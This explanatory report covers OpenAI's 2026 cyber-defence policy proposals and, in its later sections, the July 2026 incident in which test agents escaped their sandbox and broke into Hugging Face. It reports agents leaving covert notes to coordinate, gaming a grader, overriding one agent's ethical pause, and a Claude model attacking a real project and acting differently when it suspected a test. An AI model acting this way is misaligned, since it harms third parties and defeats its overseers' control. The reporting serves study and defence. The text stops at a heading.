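# OpenAI's October 2026 blueprint for empowering cyber defenders with frontier AI

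## The blueprint, its series and the basic terms

On 21 October 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II: Empowering cyber defenders*, a policy paper about artificial intelligence and computer security. The paper, which OpenAI calls a blueprint, makes recommendations that have no legal force unless a legislature or regulator turns them into rules. OpenAI is an interested party, since it builds the models that such rules would cover and supplies them to security teams.

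The paper is for governments and the AI industry. OpenAI wants governments to make AI companies and their users secure the systems they control, to help modernize cyber defenses and to strengthen public institutions. OpenAI argues for moving quickly because of what it calls the "defender's window", a limited period in which AI gives defenders an advantage, before strong offensive capabilities become widely available. Its evidence includes an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of an internal security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

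### The series and its missing third part

The blueprint is the second of three parts. The first part covers foundations, meaning common rules on transparency and accountability for the leading AI laboratories, and public bodies that can test models before release. OpenAI set out its ideas on these in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a US federal framework dated 2 June, and announced it a day later in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The June paper's title has no number, but the paper in effect became part I when OpenAI numbered its sequel. The paper also has its own three-part strategy, separate from the three parts of the series: a national law modeled on state laws, a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the US Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models), and a resilience plan across government.

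That June text already included both later themes. OpenAI asked policymakers to invest so that defensive capabilities would grow faster than offensive ones, and it wrote that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI development. The October paper covers cyber defense, and the remaining part, "Pacing the frontier", is about the pace of development. As OpenAI described it in October, this part would combine collective action among the leading labs with government measures to shift incentives, make monitoring and coordination easier and encourage international collaboration. The company promised concrete proposals "soon".

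As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a part III, but it has published several things on the same subject. On 9 September, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). On 23 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had proposed limits for the whole industry (*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and the company.

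Altman and Brockman want AI labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, a cautious lab falls behind. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's own caution put it at a competitive disadvantage in September, when it halted work on its strongest models, including tests, because an agent had broken out of a training sandbox (a closed-off computing environment).

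They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it had to pick among ten equally likely ones, so lower scores are better. But they also want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity does not measure. Somebody would still have to work out what loss of oversight each score corresponds to.

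The post is probably not part III under another name, because it opens without mentioning the series and mainly covers the labs' side of the subject. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should sit, who would check on the labs or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. One would expect government measures to settle those questions. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the post, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh on the principles, because a threshold that a lab may not cross without proof of safeguards would be a real constraint. It is a fair enough description of the present, since nobody has set such a threshold. The post is best read as a statement of principles, with the concrete proposals still to come.

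### A flaw in a hospital's booking software

The October paper assumes some knowledge of computer security, most of which an invented example can explain. Suppose a hospital lets patients book appointments on a website. Each appointment has a number, which appears in the web address when a patient opens it. The program should check that the appointment belongs to the logged-in patient, but the programmer forgot to write that check. Anyone with an account can therefore change the last digit in the address and read a stranger's appointment, including the reason for the visit.

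The missing check is a **vulnerability**, a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker could use. A factory password left unchanged on a server is also a vulnerability, even if the program running there has no flaws. An **exploit** is code or a method that makes use of a vulnerability. Here it might be a ten-line script that tries every appointment number and saves the results. A **patch** is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, in this case a line or two that checks that the appointment belongs to the person logged in.

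The software's maker might write the patch in an afternoon, but the hospital isn't protected until it installs the patch, which can take weeks. Its technicians have to test the new version, which might break the connection to the laboratory or the ward lists. They also need to find an hour when the booking desk can do without the system, and they may have other updates to install first. If the hospital has had the program altered to suit its own clinics, the standard patch may not work. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy paper from a Washington think tank, acknowledges that some vulnerabilities would need bespoke patches, though developers could share general-purpose ones as open source.

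Meanwhile the patch itself helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program, see that a check was added, and work out where it was missing. Every hospital that hasn't updated is then exposed to an exploit that is easy to write. In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, a group of Estonian specialists from government, business and academia write that the time between a flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it has fallen from months to days, and in some cases to hours (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026). If they are right, a hospital that installs patches once a month used to have a fair chance of being in time but will now often be too late.

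Some systems cannot stop for an update. For these, OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* recommends "compensating controls", which are protections around a flaw that remains unfixed. The hospital could close the faulty page to the public and take bookings by telephone until the weekend. In a worse case, an attacker finds the flaw before the maker knows about it, and prompt patching doesn't help because no patch exists. Security specialists call this a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

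A thief and a tester working for the hospital do much the same work to find the missing check. Both read the code or try odd addresses until a stranger's record comes up. The thief then writes the script. The tester may write nearly the same script to prove that the flaw is real, then run it again after the patch to confirm that it no longer works. The tester has permission and reports the result, but neither fact is visible in the code.

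Specialists therefore speak of a **dual-use capability**, one that serves both defense and attack. This creates a difficulty for AI companies, because a model that refuses every request to probe a booking system is useless to the hospital's tester, while accepting them all would help the thief. OpenAI acknowledges in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse without severely harming defensive work. Saxe (2026), who criticizes tight restrictions in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that what matters is who adopts the new capabilities, how, and how fast.

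### Models, agents and safeguards

A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify keep changing. One common measure of their security skills is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI reported that scores on such challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. These challenges are easier than breaking into a real hospital network in at least one way, because the contestant knows there is something to find.

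An **agent** is an AI model that takes actions with tools over many steps. A chatbot only answers questions, so it could explain to the hospital's tester what a missing check is. An agent could open the booking site, try out addresses, write and run the script, read the results, and try another way in if the script failed. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described the progress up to February, from models that could complete a few lines in a code editor to models that could work on their own for hours or even days.

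**Safeguards** are measures that stop or detect harmful use or behavior of a model. Developers train models to refuse requests for clear abuse, and they add other safeguards outside the model. When OpenAI's monitoring detects activity that looks unsafe, the company may block the answer, pass the request to a less capable model or take action against the user, with both automated and human review. Another safeguard is isolation, which matters most for agents. The developer runs the agent in a closed-off environment and restricts what it can reach from there. In the July test, OpenAI deliberately reduced some safeguards to see the full extent of what its models could do, and relied on isolation to contain them.

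Refusals and monitoring apply to everyone, and they hinder honest testers. OpenAI's remedy is **trusted access**, which gives vetted users models that refuse fewer security tasks than the public versions. The company then relies more on knowing who the user is and less on guessing their purpose from the wording of a request.

All of this assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. The developer of an **open-weight model** publishes its parameters, the numbers produced by training, so anyone can run and alter it. A hospital, for example, could use such a model on its own machines without sending patient records to an outside company. Lehane accepts that open models can be part of the solution in cybersecurity, partly for reasons like this. But an attacker can also run one without a provider watching, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Saxe estimates that open-weight models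 are only a few months behind closed ones. If so, restrictions on a closed model delay a determined attacker by months, which helps explain why OpenAI writes of a window.

An **inference provider** hosts and runs AI models, and a **deployer** offers models or AI-based applications to end users. If the hospital added an AI booking assistant to its website, one company might have trained the model, a cloud service might run it as the inference provider, and the software firm that built the assistant would be the deployer. The hospital's staff and patients would be the users. A weakness at any of these points could expose patients' records, and OpenAI wants governments to put security duties on all four groups. Hospitals, like power, water and payment systems, count as **critical infrastructure**, the systems a society depends on.

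### From December 2025 to October 2026

The blueprint followed ten months of announcements on the same theme, with one serious accident among them.

- **10 December 2025:** OpenAI says it will plan as though each new model could reach a "High" level of cyber capability.
- **5 February 2026:** OpenAI launches its trusted access pilot for security work.
- **29 April 2026:** The company publishes a five-pillar action plan, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026).
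- **2 June 2026:** OpenAI sets out its framework for US federal law on frontier AI.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test.
- **August 2026:** OpenAI and its supporters issue the open letter calling for a worldwide surge in cyber defense.
- **21 October 2026:** OpenAI publishes the blueprint.

A model reaches "High", the level mentioned in the December entry, if it can develop working zero-day exploits that operate remotely against well-defended systems, or if it can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI*, from 28 August, lists Microsoft and Google among the open letter's signatories. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) covered OpenAI's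 pledge, made days later in early September, and noted the increased scrutiny the company had faced since the July breach.

That breach changed what OpenAI was worried about. Its December post had dealt with people who misuse models, and its announcement of the April plan warned of malicious actors using AI to scale up their attacks. In July, the company's own agents did the damage, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. In *The Defender's Window*, an essay on the limited period in which AI can favor defenders, Brockman concedes that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real systems. In its October paper, OpenAI asked governments to get advanced AI to defenders and to impose stricter security on the firms that build it.

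## What the blueprint proposes, set against the April 2026 action plan

In its October blueprint, OpenAI asks governments to put security duties on model developers, inference providers, deployers and users, to help modernize cyber defenses, and to strengthen public institutions. Its April action plan on the same subject dealt mostly with what OpenAI itself would do.

The blueprint's opening pages describe its requests in general terms, so a deadline missing there may still appear in the detailed provisions later in the paper. But the opening does show who OpenAI thinks should carry the duties, and on this it differs a good deal from the April action plan.

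### Three requests to governments

The security requirement is the only one of the three that clearly creates a legal duty for private parties, though a legislature or regulator would have to write the rule before the four groups had to comply. OpenAI makes each group responsible for the systems it controls. This is a sensible place to begin, since an AI company can't, for example, install a hospital's patches.

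OpenAI defines inference providers and deployers but leaves "users" undefined in the opening. The word could cover both a bank that runs hundreds of agents on its network and a pensioner who asks ChatGPT for a recipe. A duty to secure one's systems is reasonable for the bank, but extending it to the pensioner would mean regulating home computers, which OpenAI presumably doesn't want. A workable statute would need a threshold, perhaps based on an organization's size or what its agents can access.

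Modernizing cyber defenses is mainly a matter of money. OpenAI wants governments to "catalyze investment in cybersecurity", give defenders advanced AI and address decades-old problems, including insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. Maintenance matters because a better tool for finding flaws would only give a hospital's technicians more patches to install. The word "catalyze" doesn't specify who would pay. Taxpayers would fund any grants. Hospitals would pay if a rule required them to replace outdated software, unless the government compensated them. Tax relief would not help a public hospital that pays no tax.

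Strengthening public institutions would also take public money, along with staff and possibly new legal powers. In June OpenAI proposed that CAISI take the leading federal role, but the opening of the October paper does not name a body for cyber defense in particular.

OpenAI's sentence is ambiguous and could also mean that governments should require the four groups to do all three things. The other reading is surely the intended one, because governments could not sensibly require a patient who uses a chatbot to strengthen public institutions. The ambiguity is more serious for modernization, where OpenAI might want governments to pay for the work themselves or to make companies contribute.

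OpenAI proposes that governments adopt the safeguards people already agree on, learn from experience, and tighten the rules as models improve. This would let governments act sooner than if they waited for a complete law. But the first rules would largely require the leading labs to do what they already say they do. Most of the benefit would come from later revisions, and legislatures are often slow to revisit a subject after passing a law on it.

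### The five pillars of the April plan

OpenAI drew up the April plan after talks with security specialists in federal and state government and at large companies. It called its approach "controlled acceleration", which meant getting strong models to trusted defenders quickly while staying able to monitor their use and intervene. OpenAI rejected both releasing cyber-capable models without restriction and confining them to a few selected organizations. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach with the more cautious position of Anthropic, the rival lab that makes Claude, which favored tighter control and more restricted access.

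Under the pillar it called "democratizing cyber defense," OpenAI planned to extend trusted access to government defenders at every level, from national security agencies to local emergency services. In industry, it would favor firms whose work protects thousands or millions of others, starting with finance. Many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities can't run such models themselves. OpenAI meant to reach them through intermediaries, such as companies that manage other organizations' security, and programs supported by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency for civilian cyber defense. Access for allied countries would grow over time.

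OpenAI asked the most of public bodies under the pillar on coordination across government and industry, though it asked only for cooperation. It wanted agencies and companies to agree on which threats to expect, exchange information about attackers faster, and identify the sectors where frontier models could help most. It preferred to use existing channels, but suggested that government could lead a real-time hub through which AI companies and cloud providers would share warnings and deploy urgent protections. Labs would also warn one another about abuse through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, or a similar group. These warnings could help a lot, because a lab that bans an account sees only its own part of an operation, and OpenAI pointed out that attackers already spread their work over several models, accounts and platforms.

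Under its pillar on securing frontier capabilities, OpenAI described how it would protect its own models from theft, leaks and distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate a stronger one's answers. It promised tighter access controls, stronger separation between sensitive systems, closer monitoring, and checks on its software and hardware supply chain. Staff would have access only to what their work required, and the company would keep records detailed enough for an investigation. Outside organizations would stress-test its security. OpenAI's example of outside help was an expanded partnership with Microsoft, which is a major investor in the company and so not fully independent of it. OpenAI also promised to support the maintainers of open-source software, the freely shared code that many other programs depend on.

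Every danger in that pillar comes from people, whether thieves, spies or disloyal employees. OpenAI does not consider anywhere in the nine-page plan that one of its models might break out of a test unprompted, as one did in July.

"Preserving visibility and control in deployment" covered the company's customers. Ordinary users would get models with default refusals and automated detection of likely abuse. Users who wanted more permissive models would have to prove their identity, make legal declarations, meet basic security standards, report abuse and accept monitoring. These obligations would be heavier for more capable models. OpenAI would also review activity after the fact and compare it with intelligence on known attackers. If the risk rose, it could block more requests, cut a customer's quota, make people log in again, move them to a lower tier or remove them.

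The last pillar was for individuals, families and small businesses, who face fraud and identity theft without a security team. OpenAI reported that people send ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam, or roughly one for every sixty of the more than 900 million people who use its products each week. The company promised simpler guidance and better protection for ChatGPT accounts.

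### From company promises to legal duties

The change between April and October is easiest to see for users. In April, a hospital that wanted the more permissive models had to accept OpenAI's security conditions as part of the service. If it broke them, OpenAI could cut it off, and the hospital could look for another supplier. The October proposal would make it a legal duty for the hospital to secure its systems, whichever supplier it chose. Legal security requirements for labs would likewise bind OpenAI's competitors, whereas OpenAI's April promises about its own security applied only to OpenAI, which was free to change them.

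OpenAI moved toward this position in stages. In the August open letter, OpenAI and its supporters were still asking for voluntary action. They asked every organization to treat cyber defense with nearly the urgency of a live incident. Security companies and their technology partners were to help operators of critical infrastructure install tools and check fixes, and to judge progress by how many organizations they had protected, how quickly they contained attacks and whether the fixes worked. Governments were to fund essential services that lacked staff or budget, and to "impose costs on attackers". Frontier AI companies were to provide money, training and access to models, and to ensure that people could trace an agent to whoever was responsible for it.

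By September, OpenAI was asking for mandatory rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that the company wanted testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting, and evaluations that a model would have to pass before release. These requirements would depend on what a model can do and apply mainly to the companies that build models. In October, OpenAI proposed extending legal duties to those who host the models, build products on them or use them. The blueprint groups people by the AI systems they control, whereas the August letter grouped them by the help they could give. Security companies therefore had a large part in the letter, but they have a duty under the blueprint only if they also build, host, deploy or use AI.

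The summer's accidents are the best argument for the change. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies have also said their models escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations or websites. Many researchers at the labs think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred. Better security at OpenAI alone would have prevented only OpenAI's own escapes.

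OpenAI would gain from the change too. A large lab has probably already paid for much of the security that a law would demand, while a small inference provider that runs open-weight models cheaply may not have. Dividing the duties among four groups also means the developer need not take all the blame after an accident. In July OpenAI had nobody to share the blame with, because it had built the models, was running them and was using them for its own test. Legislators have good reason to write the developer's share into the law explicitly, and to scale the other duties to the size and risk of each business, though OpenAI's gain doesn't make the division wrong.

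The blueprint adds alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) and the handling of accidents caused by agents, neither of which the April plan discussed. It keeps the plan's aim of getting good models to defenders and its concern with old and badly maintained software. The blueprint's opening pages include nothing from the April plan's fifth pillar and don't mention scams or households. They describe users as a group with duties, whereas the April plan treated them mainly as people who need protection. The three requests also omit the sharing of warnings between labs, though it may return in the part on pacing.

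### Deadlines, sums and penalties

The April plan had few specifics. OpenAI gave a time frame only for expanding trusted access and adding new account protections, both "in the coming days", and gave no budget. It named CISA-supported programs and the Frontier Model Forum as useful channels but did not say what either had to deliver or by when. The only form of enforcement was OpenAI's power to restrict its customers, and the plan set no consequences for OpenAI if it neglected its own promises.

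OpenAI made a more definite commitment in September. *Daybreak for frontline defenders* committed $1 billion in subsidized access to Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber defense offering, and aimed for defenders to use it up over six months. Priority went to water systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Anyone can check by the spring of 2027 whether this has happened. But the sum is a discount on OpenAI's own service, so it does not pay for technicians to install patches.

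OpenAI made a second offer on 10 September. *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced a multi-year agreement with the General Services Administration, the agency that handles much of the US government's purchasing. Federal bodies pay no license fee, normally $15 per user per month, and get half off their usage. OpenAI extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments. A county that licensed 1,000 staff would save $15,000 a month in fees. The usage discount could well be worth more if the county ran agents continuously to search its software for flaws. The offer goes a long way toward meeting the April promise about government defenders, though it also brings OpenAI many new customers.

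The opening of the October paper is less definite. In it, OpenAI urges governments to act urgently but gives no date, sum, responsible agency or penalty. So the most precise figures in OpenAI's program since April have come from its own commercial offers. For a legal duty, the most important gap is the missing standard, because a company cannot know whether it has "secured" a system until somebody defines what counts as secure.

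On 16 October, five days before the blueprint, CISA, the National Security Agency and CAISI (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the administration's preferred term for AI) published joint guidance on testing AI agents. According to Johnson, the agencies advise AI companies to build stronger technical barriers around tests and to use outside tools to check that a model stays within its permissions. They also recommend that companies search their systems for anything an agent has left behind so it can return later or pass messages to other agents, and that they write policies on when to shut down a model or a test. Under the guidance, senior executives should decide whether to pause or restart a project only after hearing about the risks.

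The guidance is voluntary. Congress or a regulator could make parts of it binding, which would supply some of the requirements for developers that the October proposal lacks, but wouldn't settle who inspects them. The agencies recommend independent external auditors, and Johnson reports complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on a few little-known research organizations, such as METR, and too little on established security firms. The agencies also warn against relying on AI monitors alone, but METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because people cannot read so much data.

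### An agent breaks into a laboratory

A hypothetical case shows how the four duties might work. The firm that makes the hospital's booking software adds an agent that arranges blood tests at an outside laboratory. The firm builds the agent on an AI company's frontier model, which a cloud service hosts. One night the laboratory's booking connection fails. The agent has instructions to book every test by morning, so it looks for another way in. It finds a maintenance page on the laboratory's website, tries the factory password, which still works, and books the tests. In the process it opens the records of patients from other hospitals, though nobody told it to do this or to get around the failed connection.

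OpenAI's principle is that each group secures the systems it controls. The measures in the table's last column are one reasonable way to apply it. No law yet prescribes this division of responsibility.

| Group | In this case | What it controls | What it might owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The AI company | The model's training and the tests before release | Train the model to stop at a locked door, test whether it does, and warn customers of known failures |
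| Inference provider | The cloud service | The machines that run the model, and their logs | Keep those machines secure, watch for signs of intrusion, and be able to stop the agent |
| Deployer | The booking-software firm | The agent's tools, passwords and instructions | Let the agent contact only the laboratory's booking system, and make it ask a person when that fails |
| User | The hospital | Its staff accounts and its own network | Protect its logins, limit what it lets the agent see, and name someone who can switch it off |

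The cloud service's share of responsibility is the hardest to settle because it depends on where part of the agent runs. The model produces text, such as a request to open a certain web page, and a separate program, called the harness, carries the request out. If the harness runs on the cloud service's machines, the service controls the connection to the laboratory and could have blocked it. If it runs on the software firm's own servers, the cloud service handles only the text going in and out, not the connection, and the break-in would be mostly the software firm's responsibility. Johnson reports that the October guidance directs security teams to assess the harness, the host machine and the wider network as well as the model. But the guidance deals with tests at AI companies and offers much less to a software firm whose product is already in use at hospitals.

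An open-weight model would shift more of the duty to whoever hosts it. Its developer can't withdraw it after publication, so the developer's duty could cover little beyond training, testing and the decision to publish. If the hospital ran the model on its own machines and built its own assistant, the hospital would be provider, deployer and user at once, and the same few technicians would probably do all three jobs.

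The laboratory could have prevented the break-in more easily than anyone else, by changing a password. But it isn't one of the four groups in this case, because it didn't build, host, deploy or use the agent. Its mistake is an example of the weak access controls that OpenAI wants governments to address through modernization. So a government that imposed the security duties but put off spending on modernization would leave the laboratory as vulnerable as before.

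Stopping the agent could also do harm. OpenAI's April list of measures included removing a customer's access. In this case the cloud service's customer is the software firm, so closing its account would also stop the booking assistant at every other hospital that uses it. A switch that turns off only one hospital's agent would be better, but someone has to build it beforehand, and a rule would have to assign that job to the cloud service or the software firm.

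Somebody then has to tell the laboratory. The cloud service may notice the odd behavior first, but only the software firm knows what the agent was supposed to do, and the hospital may learn of the problem when someone calls to complain. If the agent carried a traceable identity, as the August letter recommends, the laboratory could at least find out whose it was. The incident reporting that OpenAI asked Congress for in September would help if the law named one party to report and set a deadline. Otherwise, each of the four could reasonably assume that another had reported the incident. The laboratory would also want to know who pays for the damage, which a duty to secure one's own systems does not by itself determine.

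## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

The blueprint argues from a real break-in that followed much the same pattern as the invented laboratory one. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to OpenAI's test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company knew who was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives a much fuller account. Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behavior comes from OpenAI, which has a lot to lose from the story. But the security company CrowdStrike helped check the findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behavior separately. OpenAI also had little reason to invent the most unflattering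 parts of the account.

### The test and the message board

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in software to retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI used versions of its models that refused less often than the public ones, and ran them without the automatic filters that block customers' high-risk requests. This was reasonable in itself, because a model that refuses to attack anything gets a low score however capable it is, and its developer learns little about what someone could do with a stolen copy.

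The test included GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI's customers could already use. Most of the damage came from Internal Model 1, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. But the agents could install software packages through a shared service on OpenAI's network, and that service had its own internet connection for fetching them.

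Agents had been misusing this service since the spring, when OpenAI was training several research models. On 12 May one of them left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others began to read and write notes, and the service became what OpenAI calls a message board, although these agents were supposed to work alone. On 26 May an agent got the service to contact the internet on its behalf. The agents shared such discoveries on the board, so an agent that could not have found a way out alone could read how another had done it.

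By 4 July the agents were using the service so heavily that it broke down. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials (passwords and digital keys) and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July agents had set up a new board and were back on the internet.

In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team at OpenAI saw the two main warning signs, the message board activity and the forbidden internet access. This is probably the most damaging part of OpenAI's account. The leaders in charge of the July response didn't know the board existed or understand what the agents were doing with it. They treated the breakdown as an ordinary security fault and repaired it fairly quickly.

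### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

On 9 July an agent looking for ExploitGym answers broke into a third party's application on Modal, a cloud platform. It found nothing useful there but kept its access as a base for later attacks. The next day an agent collected 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them with the other agents.

The main intrusion began on 11 July. The agents used the credentials and some previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own code on dozens of servers and take full control of one. They obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging system. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private evaluation data into a publicly readable dataset. From 13 to 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own network again and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on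 its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion early that week, closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. In its disclosure, the company reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets that developers download. Such tampering was the greatest danger, because a single altered model could have spread to many other organizations. The company was still checking whether the agents had reached any partner or customer data, and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

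Hugging Face had also gone to the police, though it still did not know whose agents these were. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, wrote that the breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited, and that similar behavior in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

OpenAI and the state of California disagree about how the company found out. OpenAI says its own monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July and its investigators connected this to Hugging Face a day later. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Hugging Face's disclosure had been public for three days when the monitoring alert came, so OpenAI's staff could well have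 known of an attack without realizing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On either account, the agents had started attacking Hugging Face's servers about eight days before OpenAI understood what they were doing.

On 28 July OpenAI reported that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. They sent traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read the other two. Agents in other tests had entered a few more such accounts. By November, according to the Attorney General, OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may measure different things, since a loss of control need not involve anyone else's account. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page that OpenAI updates as it finds new cases, describes the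 Hugging Face incident as the most severe so far.

### Why the agents kept going

The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Some of these 198 may have no known solution. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

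Most of the agents had already obtained the flag by cheating. But some had read the public paper on ExploitGym and learned that its grading program also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw. They therefore kept attacking Hugging Face, in some cases for days, to find a solution that would pass. OpenAI's version of the grading program did not include that check, and OpenAI concludes that the effort did not improve their scores.

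Some agents recognized that they were going too far. One paused after reasoning that its task covered only the test software and that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization. Others left the board because they considered the activity unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. An agent's objections in its own reasoning are therefore not a reliable safeguard, because a message from another agent can override them.

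OpenAI traces part of the behavior to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training rewarded some of this. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that better infrastructure and safeguards will therefore not be enough. He writes that developers would have to fix the training itself and that they don't know how.

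OpenAI has since produced some evidence that safeguards can help a lot even when training is flawed. It repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, and found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the behavior was much more common in the stripped-down test than it would be for customers. But a lab that runs hundreds of thousands of attempts could still expect some break-ins at the lower rate. Mowshowitz is also considering future models that are better at getting around safeguards.

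### 17,000 events and a blocked investigation

Hugging Face found the intrusion using language models that sort through its security alerts and pick out the few that matter. A combination of these alerts revealed the attack. To work out what the agents had done, the company then had to go through the log they had left, which contained more than 17,000 events, including decoys, from many short-lived sandboxes. This would normally have taken a team of people days.

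The responders first gave the log to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines to analyze the log. Hugging Face reports that the model helped it reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys, all within hours. Running the model in-house also avoided sending the working credentials in the log to an outside firm during the break-in.

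The safeguards blocked the responders for the same reason that they hinder honest testers. Suppose the hospital finds the thief's ten-line script in its logs. A technician pastes it into a chatbot and asks what it does and which appointments it copied. The thief could send the same message to find out why the script had missed half the records. A filter that has only the text to go on cannot distinguish the two requests, even if the technician explains that the hospital is the victim, because the thief could write that too.

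Incident response is an especially hard case for such filters. An ordinary tester can often describe a flaw in general terms, but a responder has to submit large numbers of the attacker's actual commands. A filter that blocked only one event in a hundred would have left about 170 events in Hugging Face's log unanalyzed, any of which might have revealed a stolen credential. A looser filter would let more attackers through. Access programs for vetted defenders are meant to avoid this problem, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its own program after the incident.

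Hugging Face didn't say which providers had blocked it, and it stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. This is good advice for a technology company, but a reader asked below Hugging Face's disclosure whether smaller victims without the hardware to run a model would be left exposed. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on fairly modest equipment. But the hospital's technicians would still have to set it up in advance, and they already struggle to find an hour for patches.

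At the time, Hugging Face suspected that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. In fact, OpenAI itself had reduced the safeguards for its test, so the attacking agents had fewer restrictions than the responders who first tried to analyze the attack.

### Similar cases at Anthropic and in Britain

Anthropic found three comparable cases in its own evaluation runs, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI's research network. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, also had an accident in July, when it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's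 incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was real and unrelated to the test. The model attacked just as often, even though, when asked separately, it frequently said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so their better behavior may partly reflect that suspicion. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

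In the British case, the testers had left the internet connection on, so the model did not have to escape from anything, as OpenAI's did. A stronger sandbox would have made no difference unless the testers had also turned the connection off.

### What OpenAI changed

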